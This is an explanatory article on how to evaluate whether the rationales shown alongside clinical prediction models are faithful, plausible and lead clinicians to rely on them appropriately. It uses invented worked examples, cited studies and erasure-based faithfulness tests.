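# Measuring whether the rationales of clinical prediction models earn clinicians' trust

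## Clinical predictions, the reasons given for them, and trust

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's diagnosis, risk or outcome from data such as blood tests, vital signs, scans or written notes, and gives the result as a probability or a category. Many of these models are too large for anyone to follow their calculations from start to finish, so developers increasingly present reasons with the prediction, called its rationale. A rationale can be the measurements that most affected the prediction, a marked sentence in a report, a coloured region on a scan or a written argument.

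Clinicians want reasons for a model's predictions. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, cite interviews in which clinicians asked to see which features a model had used so they could check that those features were appropriate. Clinicians also have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. However, the paper concludes that nobody has yet proved the benefits of such reasons in practice. Proving them would require measurement, and "trust in the model" covers several things that need to be measured separately.

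### An invented patient

Suppose an intensive-care unit uses a model with six inputs to estimate the probability that a patient will die in hospital. Two of the inputs are lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Two more indicate how well the kidneys are working. These are urine output and creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys clear poorly. The last two are the patient's age and whether the admission fell on a weekend.

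A 74-year-old arrives on a Saturday, and the model predicts a risk of 0.80. The model is invented, so its workings are fully known. It starts from the unit's average prediction, 0.15, and adds an amount for each input, based on how this patient differs from the average patient.

| Input | This patient | Added to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 5.2 mmol/L | 0.03 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 58 mmHg | 0.02 |
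| Creatinine | 2.1 mg/dL | 0.04 |
| Urine output | 20 mL per hour | 0.03 |
| Age | 74 years | 0.08 |
| Weekend admission | Yes | 0.45 |

The additions total 0.65, of which the day of the week contributes 0.45. A model could learn to rely on the day if, for example, the hospital that supplied its training data took planned surgical patients on weekdays and only emergencies at weekends. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a case with real data in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

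Real models offer no such table. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict death from the diagnosis codes and laboratory results of 137,778 patients in MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of health records. Nobody can read from such a network how much each laboratory result added to a prediction, so a rationale has to take the table's place.

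### The forms a rationale takes

The most common form is the attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction, as in the right-hand column above. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an attribution method that starts from the average prediction. It credits each input with the change in the expected prediction when that input's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The invented model only adds, so if its inputs are assumed to be independent, the order makes no difference and SHAP would return exactly that column.

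LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, makes many altered copies of the patient, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. They depend on how the method generates the copies, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns, so they can change from one run to the next. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as an average patient or a black image, to the actual input and sums how sensitive the output is to each input along the way.

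Some neural networks compute attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next step, and developers display those weights as an attribution. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) examined this practice on two collections of medical records and five prediction tasks, and found it unwarranted. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey, gives the same caution about attention, which is routine in models of sepsis and intensive-care mortality. The problem may lie more with the raw weights than with attention itself, since Fan and colleagues got the most faithful attributions in most of their comparisons when they combined attention with gradients. In the same tests, LIME did worse than random highlighting in three of nine pairings of model and task.

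These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two attributions of one prediction was below 0.5. They also show how two attributions can differ without either being wrong. If a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit when the baseline sets both to 0. It gives the second input all the credit when the baseline sets only that input to 0 and leaves the first at 1. Similarly, an attribution of a patient's higher risk means little until the reader knows whether she is being compared with the average patient or with the same patient with normal blood pressure.

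When the data are text, a rationale can be an extracted passage. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, used cancer pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis of where the tumour began. The highlights averaged about 14 words, in reports of nearly 600. A model can mark passages too. For scans, the rationale is usually a heatmap, which uses colour to show how much of the model's output is attributed to each region of the image. A doctor can then see which part of the scan led to the recommendation. Sundararajan and colleagues hoped that doctors could also learn where the model is weak and compensate.

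The newest form of rationale is a prose argument, often laid out in steps, that a language model can return with its answer. For the patient above, it might write that high lactate and low arterial pressure point to shock, that the kidneys are failing, and that the risk of death is therefore about 80%. This argument is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached the number, even though it reads as if it does. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) removed such steps one at a time on 100 medical exam questions, and only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

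### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished a rationale's faithfulness from its plausibility, which researchers had tended to conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to people, which in medicine means how closely it agrees with what clinicians consider good reasons.

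For the Saturday patient, the more plausible rationale is the less faithful one. If the screen displays "0.80, because of lactate and mean arterial pressure", an intensive-care physician would probably accept the rationale without question. It is almost entirely unfaithful, because those two inputs together supplied only 0.05 of the 0.65 by which this patient's prediction exceeds the average. If the screen displays "0.80, because of weekend admission", the physician would find the rationale absurd, even though it is largely faithful, since that input supplied 0.45 of the 0.65.

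The absurd rationale is more useful because it exposes a fault that someone can repair. The lactate-and-pressure rationale gives the physician no reason to question the score, even though an equally sick patient who arrives on a Tuesday will get a much lower one. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a reason attached, a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge assumes the prediction was based on it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the parallel example of a medical student who has memorised that suddenly confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student will score well in exams but will fail with a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle ECG finding.

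Clinicians therefore cannot judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if clinicians knew how the model reached its output, they would not need a rationale. Better decisions by users do not show that a rationale is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

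Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A rationale simpler than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful it is and whether that is enough for its intended use. "Weekend admission and age" accounts for 0.53 of the patient's 0.65, while the weekend alone accounts for 0.45. Without a table of such figures, an evaluator has to estimate how faithful a rationale is by removing inputs and observing how the prediction changes.

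### Trustworthiness, stated trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning a particular thing people expect of it, if it is capable of keeping that contract. A contract might be that the model's risk estimates are accurate in this hospital, or that it does not score patients by the calendar. The invented model breaks the second of these.

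A clinician can trust a model that isn't trustworthy. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they suggest testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. A doctor who trusts a model because its interface looks polished will keep trusting it after its predictions deteriorate. Likewise, if a display would present lactate and blood pressure as the reasons for a prediction regardless of how the model used them, the trust it produces is unwarranted, even when the prediction is right.

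Stated trust is the trust a clinician reports in a questionnaire or rating. Reliance is what the clinician does with the prediction, such as adopting or overriding it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows that results can appear to conflict when researchers use "trust" for both. One experiment defined trust as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine, which is reliance, and found that highlights and examples raised it. Another measured stated trust with a survey scale and found that explanations made no difference.

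Trusting a model and following its advice are related, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following it. Scharowski and colleagues note that workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether people follow advice. For example, a tired registrar may follow a model she doubts, and a consultant who trusts the model may still override its prediction of 0.80 after examining the patient.

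### Why more trust is not the aim

Developers often present reasons in the hope of raising trust, but more trust can lead clinicians to accept wrong predictions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and rejecting incorrect ones.

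A predicted risk of 0.80 is not wrong merely because the patient survives, so the probability must be converted into a label before it can be counted as right or wrong. Suppose the unit labels each risk "high" or "low" and later checks the label against the outcome. Over 100 patients, the label is right for 80 and wrong for 20. A clinician with complete trust follows all 100 labels and makes 20 errors. A more sceptical colleague follows 74 of the right labels and rejects 14 of the wrong ones, so she makes 12 errors, and her patients do better even though she relies on the model less.

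A persuasive rationale can push clinicians towards complete trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which written explanations supporting the AI's answer caused over-reliance, because people believed plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). They seem to have followed the advice somewhat more, which helps when most of it is right, without getting better at spotting bad advice.

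Sometimes a good rationale should lower trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that explanations should increase distrust in an untrustworthy model, and by that standard the weekend rationale succeeds if it leads the physician to disregard the 0.80. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that showing reasons to nephrology and obstetrics staff amplified both trust and distrust, and that trust collapsed immediately when features had illogical weights. Such a collapse is justified if the rationale is faithful, meaning that the model really used the illogical feature, but if the attribution method alone produced the odd weight, the clinicians may have rejected a sound model.

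Someone evaluating the intensive-care model's rationales therefore has four questions to answer, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. Did these reasons drive the output? Only experiments on the model can tell.
2. Do clinicians find them sound? This is a matter for clinical judgement.
3. Do they raise trust, compared with the same prediction shown without reasons?
4. Is that trust well placed, so that clinicians follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

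## What accuracy scores leave out

Readers cannot answer any of these four questions from the performance scores that developers usually publish. Those scores compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes or an answer key, and don't take into account the reasons displayed beside each prediction. A model can therefore score well even if its rationales are unfaithful or medically wrong, or lead their readers to make worse decisions.

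### What the usual scores measure

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above patients who will not. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), often shortened to AUC. When the outcome is death, the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

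Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for five intensive-care patients. The two who die had predicted risks of 0.80 and 0.30, and the three who survive had 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. Pairing each death with each survivor gives six pairs, and the model ranks all of them correctly except 0.30 against 0.40. Its AUROC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

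Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 patients a risk of about 0.80, roughly 40 of them will die. A model can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every prediction leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order, but makes the predicted risks far too low. A model that gives everyone the unit's average risk of 0.15 is right on average but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

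The usual score for language models is accuracy on medical exams, the share of multiple-choice questions where the model picks the option in the answer key.

All of these scores need only predictions and outcomes or correct answers, so none would change if someone replaced every rationale on the unit's screens with "because of the patient's surname". In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as how often predictions are correct, regardless of how or why the model made them.

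A high score also doesn't rule out the fault in the invented model. If a hospital's Saturday patients do die more often, relying on the day of the week can improve both the AUROC and the calibration on that hospital's records.

### What can stand in for an answer key

An evaluator can check a predicted death against hospital records, but nobody records the correct reason for a prediction. The evaluator can instead compare a rationale with the model's behaviour or with medical knowledge, or measure how it affects the clinician who reads it. These methods produce different kinds of scores.

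| | Accuracy of the prediction | Faithfulness of the rationale | Plausibility of the rationale | Effect on the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | Recorded outcome or answer key | The model's output when someone alters its inputs or reasoning steps | Medical knowledge | The same task without the rationale |
| Unit scored | A pair of patients (AUROC), a group of patients (calibration) or a question (exam) | One rationale together with its prediction | One rationale, or one word, region or step in it | One clinician's rating or decision on one case |
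| Role of the rater | None, once the outcomes or key exist | None | Judges the rationale, or marks the evidence to compare it with | Is the subject of the experiment |
| Repeatability | The same predictions and key always give the same score | High for a fixed procedure, but the score can change with the way inputs are removed | Depends on who rates, so the evaluator has to report agreement between raters | Varies with the clinicians, the cases and their experience of the model |
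| What a high score permits one to conclude | The model predicts well for patients like these | The rationale names what drove the output | Clinicians consider the reasons sound | The rationale raises trust or improves decisions in the setting tested |

A high score in one column is little evidence of a high score in the next. The pneumonia model below was accurate partly because it had learned a pattern that could have killed patients if clinicians had acted on it.

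### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

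Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors thought the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The records therefore showed how often asthmatics died with intensive care, but someone deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely she is to die without it.

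A small calculation shows the danger. The model that Caruana and colleagues later built gives each feature a score in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). It adds these scores to a baseline and converts the total to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The other figures here are invented:

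- A patient's age and test results add 0.5. Her total is −1.7, a risk of 15%.
- She also has asthma, which the model scores at −0.5. Her total falls to −2.2, a risk of 10%. A hospital that admits patients above 12% sends her home because she has asthma.
- An expert changes the asthma score to +0.5. Her total becomes −1.2, a risk of 23%, and the hospital admits her.

The expert's repair would probably lower the model's accuracy score. Asthmatics in the test records died less often, so the unrepaired model, which predicts that asthma lowers risk, fits those records better. Caruana (2022) makes this point in a set of slides. He considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

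The 2015 analysis used records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Its model consists of one curve per feature plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see how each feature changes the risk. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. On 4,352 test patients the model's AUROC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that are much harder to read, but a reader could not detect the asthma problem from these scores.

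The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because the rule-based system had. They did not observe the networks using it, although the story is often told that way. They knew several ways to correct the rule, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

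### Right answers with flawed reasons

Language models write out their reasons, so clinicians can check them directly. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked the reasons given by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave it 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz about clinical images. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer.

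GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. Physicians scored 77.8% without reference material, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 95.2% with it. The physicians then judged each part of the model's rationale. About 60 of its roughly 169 correct answers (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

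A model can misread the image in a clinical question and still answer correctly, because the text often contains enough information. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its accuracy.

The 35.5% is less reliable than the 81.6%. For the 35.5%, one physician rated each question, already knowing the official answer and explanation. When additional physicians rated the 34 internal-medicine cases, agreement was 0.698 for the reasoning but only 0.470 for the image descriptions, where most of the flaws were (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance; 1 is perfect agreement). Across the specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws (a rank correlation of 0.917). A different panel could well have reported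 a different percentage. The ratings also covered only medical correctness, so they don't show whether the written reasons produced the answers.

Jin and colleagues collected the responses in October 2023 and March 2024, so their percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the gap they found between scoring an answer and scoring its reasons exists for any model.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. A model that had worked out that the patient needed only reassurance, for example, should choose the new option because reassurance was no longer listed.

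All six models did worse, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B fell most, from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues interpret such falls as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. However, the altered questions may be harder. On the original questions a model can pick the best option on the list, while on the altered ones it has to rule out every other option. Doctors might do worse on them too, but the study did not test any. It scored only the answers, so it shows that exam accuracy can be fragile but not which rationales were bad.

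Exam scores may not be a good guide to accuracy in practice. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work in which a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases. The ranking of models could also reverse when researchers moved from exam questions to health records. Scoring the reasoning is an alternative, but Jiang and colleagues found no single rubric that covers all of clinical reasoning.

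### Three levels of evaluation and their costs

An evaluator who decides to score the rationales themselves must then choose whom to involve. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

A functionally-grounded evaluation judges an explanation without human subjects, using a formal measure as a proxy for its quality, such as how few inputs it names. This avoids the time, expense and ethics approval that experiments on people require. But the proxy may have nothing to do with what helps a user, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this approach mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure. It also suits methods that are still immature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

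A human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on simplified tasks and can use lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would need to change for the model to give a different output. For the Saturday patient, someone who had read "because of weekend admission" would correctly suggest changing the day, while someone who had read "because of lactate and mean arterial pressure" would suggest changes that barely affect the prediction. However, success on a simplified task may not carry over to the ward.

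In an application-grounded evaluation, doctors make diagnoses or other decisions with the explanations in front of them, and the evaluator measures, for example, whether they catch more errors. This gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on its intended task. It also takes the most expert time and the most careful design. Using a shorter or partial version of the task makes it easier to find willing doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the comparison should include explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation can help.

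The levels cannot simply be ranked from worse to better evidence. An experiment on the model measures faithfulness more directly than any panel of experts could, but it cannot show that a faithful rationale helps an intensive-care physician in practice.

### The dispute over validation and explanation

Some researchers doubt that this effort is worthwhile. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation techniques can cause problems when doctors use them to make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, which means testing predictions on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere. They consider this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against making explainability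 a condition for clinical use. MIT News quotes press coverage of their reasoning, which is that the techniques can describe broadly how a system works, but their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) takes the same position and adds impact studies, which measure how a model changes decisions in care. It warns that readers struggle to avoid interpreting explanations causally. They may then trust a model because it confirms their beliefs, or dismiss a sound one because its explanations conflict with clinical knowledge.

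Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They hold that every model needs thorough evaluation, whether or not it also needs explanations. They accept that explanations of individual cases are problematic for images, because a highlighted region may look like a kidney to the doctor while the model is responding to something else. They argue that health records are different because a variable such as glucose has a clear meaning. A clinician who sees that glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense and report a problem if it does not.

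The claim that explanations of individual cases are unreliable is well supported for images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes them as unstable, of limited fidelity to the model and insufficiently validated in clinical use. The evidence for health records is more mixed, since the tests by Fan and colleagues found large differences between attribution methods. Researchers can only know that explanations are unreliable by testing them, so the claim is a reason to measure rationales before displaying them.

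Validation can only partly replace checking a model's rationale. External validation could well expose the weekend model, because its predictions would fail at a hospital that also performs planned surgery on Saturdays. It would probably not expose the asthma model. Other hospitals also treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively, so the model's predictions would look good there too, even if an evaluator checked asthmatic patients separately. An impact study might reveal the harm, but only after the model had led doctors to send some asthmatic patients home. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect data free of the bias that aggressive treatment introduces.

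The asthma case is weaker support for Cinà and colleagues than it first appears. The researchers found the problem in a rule that applied to all patients, in a model they could read. They didn't use explanations of individual predictions, which are what Ghassemi and colleagues object to. The doctors also had to supply the causal knowledge, since the rule didn't include intensive care. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) similarly argues that explanation methods can describe how a model works but are of limited use in judging whether it makes medical sense.

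Cinà and colleagues' argument about health records has another gap. A clinician who knows what glucose is still cannot tell from the rationale whether the model used glucose, so the check they describe works only if someone has already tested whether the rationale is faithful to the model.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues also argue that explanations help developers discard bad models before expensive trials. In the 2022 preprint of their article, they wrote that developers discard the "vast majority" of models before the test phase because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. In the 2025 version, they say only that models "may be discarded" in this way. They give no count in either version.

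*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) also discusses a third option, which is to use models that are readable by design. This did not reduce accuracy for pneumonia, where Caruana and colleagues' readable model had the highest AUROC of those they compared. The model consists of its curves, so nobody needs to test whether the curves represent it faithfully. Clinicians can still misread them, for instance by concluding that asthma protects people.

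A hospital that displays only the predicted risk can reasonably concentrate on validating that prediction. If it also displays a rationale, clinicians will respond to something that the validation did not test. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may not make users more likely to follow a system's predictions and can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

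## Testing whether highlighted inputs drove the prediction

The additive model that gave the Saturday patient a risk of 0.80 does not need this test, because its table shows what each input contributed. But suppose the unit replaces it with a neural network that uses the same six inputs and also predicts 0.80. If the inputs named in a rationale drove that prediction, removing them should lower it sharply, and removing the others should barely change it.

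### Removing inputs and re-running the model

For each patient in a test sample, the evaluator follows these steps:

1. Rank the inputs from the largest attribution to the smallest.
2. Remove the top fraction, such as the top 10%, by giving those inputs a neutral value.
3. Run the same model on the altered patient and record how far its prediction falls.
4. Go back to the original patient, remove everything except the top fraction, and record the fall again.
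5. Repeat at several fractions.
6. Repeat the whole test with the inputs in random order, and compare the results.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that mark passages of text, set out the formulas for the two falls. Let p be the probability the model gives to the class it predicted from the full input x, and let R be the inputs named in the rationale:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

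sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

If the model predicts that a patient will survive, p is the probability of survival, because removing the reasons for that prediction should lower that probability. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the highlighted inputs were removed, which counts against the rationale.

Suppose one attribution method gives the Saturday patient rationale A and another gives rationale B. The last column shows the average for three randomly drawn inputs.

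| | Rationale A | Rationale B | Three random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs named | Lactate, arterial pressure, weekend admission | Lactate, arterial pressure, creatinine | Any three of the six |
| Prediction from all inputs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prediction without the named inputs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prediction from the named inputs alone | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
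| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Removing the three inputs in rationale B lowers the prediction no more than removing three inputs at random, although a physician would probably prefer B because it names three recognised signs of severe illness. Without the random column, B's comprehensiveness of 0.30 could look like a good result. Rationale A is much more faithful because it includes the weekend input.

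The evaluator should compare rationales of the same length. A rationale that included all six inputs would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and probably the highest comprehensiveness, but it would not show the physician which inputs drove the prediction.

Random rankings can be hard to beat. On one of the *ERASER* tasks, a model read articles about clinical trials and inferred whether a treatment had changed an outcome. Highlighting words by their attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random words and 0.046 for a gradient method. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the random one. Rationale A would then get 1.8 for comprehensiveness and rationale B 1.0. The ratio becomes meaningless when the random score is close to zero, as it was for the trial articles, so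 it is safer to report both numbers.

A single fraction can also mislead, because it ignores the order of the inputs within it. The area over the perturbation curve averages the fall over several steps:

area = [sum of p(x) − p(x without R_k), for k = 0 to K] / (K + 1)

Here R_k is the set of top-ranked inputs removed by step k. No inputs have been removed at step 0, so that term is zero. *ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. With only six inputs, the evaluator can remove them one at a time.

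| Order of removal | Fall after one | Fall after two | Fall after three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend, lactate, pressure | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Lactate, pressure, weekend | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Lactate, pressure, creatinine | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The top two rows both contain rationale A's inputs and end at the same fall of 0.55, but the area is larger when the weekend input is ranked first. Sufficiency has a matching curve, made by adding inputs in order of rank.

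Published comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores need to be checked against the formula. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) reports both as averages over every removal step, on a diabetes dataset and a heart-disease dataset. An average difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports a comprehensiveness of 1.80 and a sufficiency of 2.21 for its own method on the heart-disease data. Conti and colleagues may have added up the steps without dividing by the number of steps. That error would not change the ranking of methods, but the reported values are not safe to compare with scores from another study.

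### What to put in place of a removed input

An evaluator can delete a word from a report, but the network needs all six of its numeric inputs. The evaluator has to replace a removed number with another value, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the choice of replacement determines what the attribution means.

| Replacement | Lactate of 5.2 mmol/L becomes | What the fall measures | Main weakness |
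|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0, or a code for "not measured" | The effect of having no result | Zero is unrealistic, and a missing test is itself information |
| Population median | 1.6, say | The effect of differing from a typical patient | Can contradict the patient's other results |
| Nearest earlier value | 4.9, from six hours before | The effect of the change since then | Leaves a persistently high value in place |

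Research code often tests an input's influence by replacing its value with zero. If the developers rescaled every input to have an average of 0, this substitutes the average value. Otherwise, zero may be unrealistic for the patients being studied. For example, a mean arterial pressure of zero would mean that the patient's heart had stopped.

A code for "not measured" can itself affect a model's prediction. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so the model can learn from whether a result exists. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes this problem for a test that shuffles each input between patients. The shuffle moves the "missing" codes along with the values, so the score for a partly recorded input combines the effect of its value with the effect of whether it was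 recorded.

The median works well for the weekend input. Most admissions fall on weekdays, so the median is "no", whereas the mean would be a fraction no real patient has. The nearest earlier value doesn't work for this input, because the day of admission never changes during a stay. An evaluator who used earlier values for every input would leave this one unchanged and conclude that it had no effect. Age has the same problem.

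One advantage of replacing a laboratory result with the average or the last earlier value is that the model's training data may already include such replacements. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) uses both to fill gaps in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV database. Records filled in this way give a network many examples of these values during training.

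The value used to replace removed inputs can change which attribution method scores higher. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, tested attribution methods on a network that predicts death from MIMIC-III records. Their score adds up the changes in prediction as inputs are removed. When they replaced the removed values with averages, ContraLSP scored 0.048 and TimeX++ scored 0.017. With zeros, ContraLSP scored 0.051 and TimeX++ scored 0.074. The score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.243 to 0.549, with no change to the network or the attributions.

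In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same instability among more than 15 methods on photographs, and proved that it arises even in a model that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one input is 10 with a weight of 0.02, and another is 1 with a weight of 0.1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.20 and 0.10 respectively, so the first looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 0.01 and 0.05, so the second looks more important. Setting inputs to zero therefore favours methods that take the input's size into account, such as Integrated Gradients, while adding noise favours methods that report only the model's sensitivity.

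The right replacement depends on the question. The median suits a comparison with a typical patient, and the earlier value suits a comparison with the same patient that morning. The evaluator should choose a replacement before seeing the scores, then repeat the test with another to see whether the ranking of methods holds.

### How the scores go wrong

Replacing some values and leaving others can create a patient who could not exist. If the evaluator sets creatinine to the median but leaves urine output at 20 mL per hour, the altered patient has normal creatinine and almost no urine. The prediction may fall because creatinine mattered, or because the training data contained no such combination and the network's output for it is erratic.

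Sufficiency tests probably move records further from the training data than comprehensiveness tests do, because they replace everything outside the rationale. In a record with 500 results, keeping the top 10% means inventing values for the other 450. Picard and colleagues found a similar contrast with images. When they removed the most important pixels first, 80% of the test's score came from images fairly close to the training data, but when they started from a blank image and added those pixels back, 80% came from images far from it.

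Drawing the replacement from similar patients keeps the record realistic but removes less information. Patients with low blood pressure and failing kidneys often have high lactate, so a lactate value borrowed from one of them may be almost as high as the original. Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in all the existing replacements they tested. The ones that removed information well produced unrealistic images. Their own method, which generates a replacement image for each model, improved the trade-off, but their evidence is from photographs.

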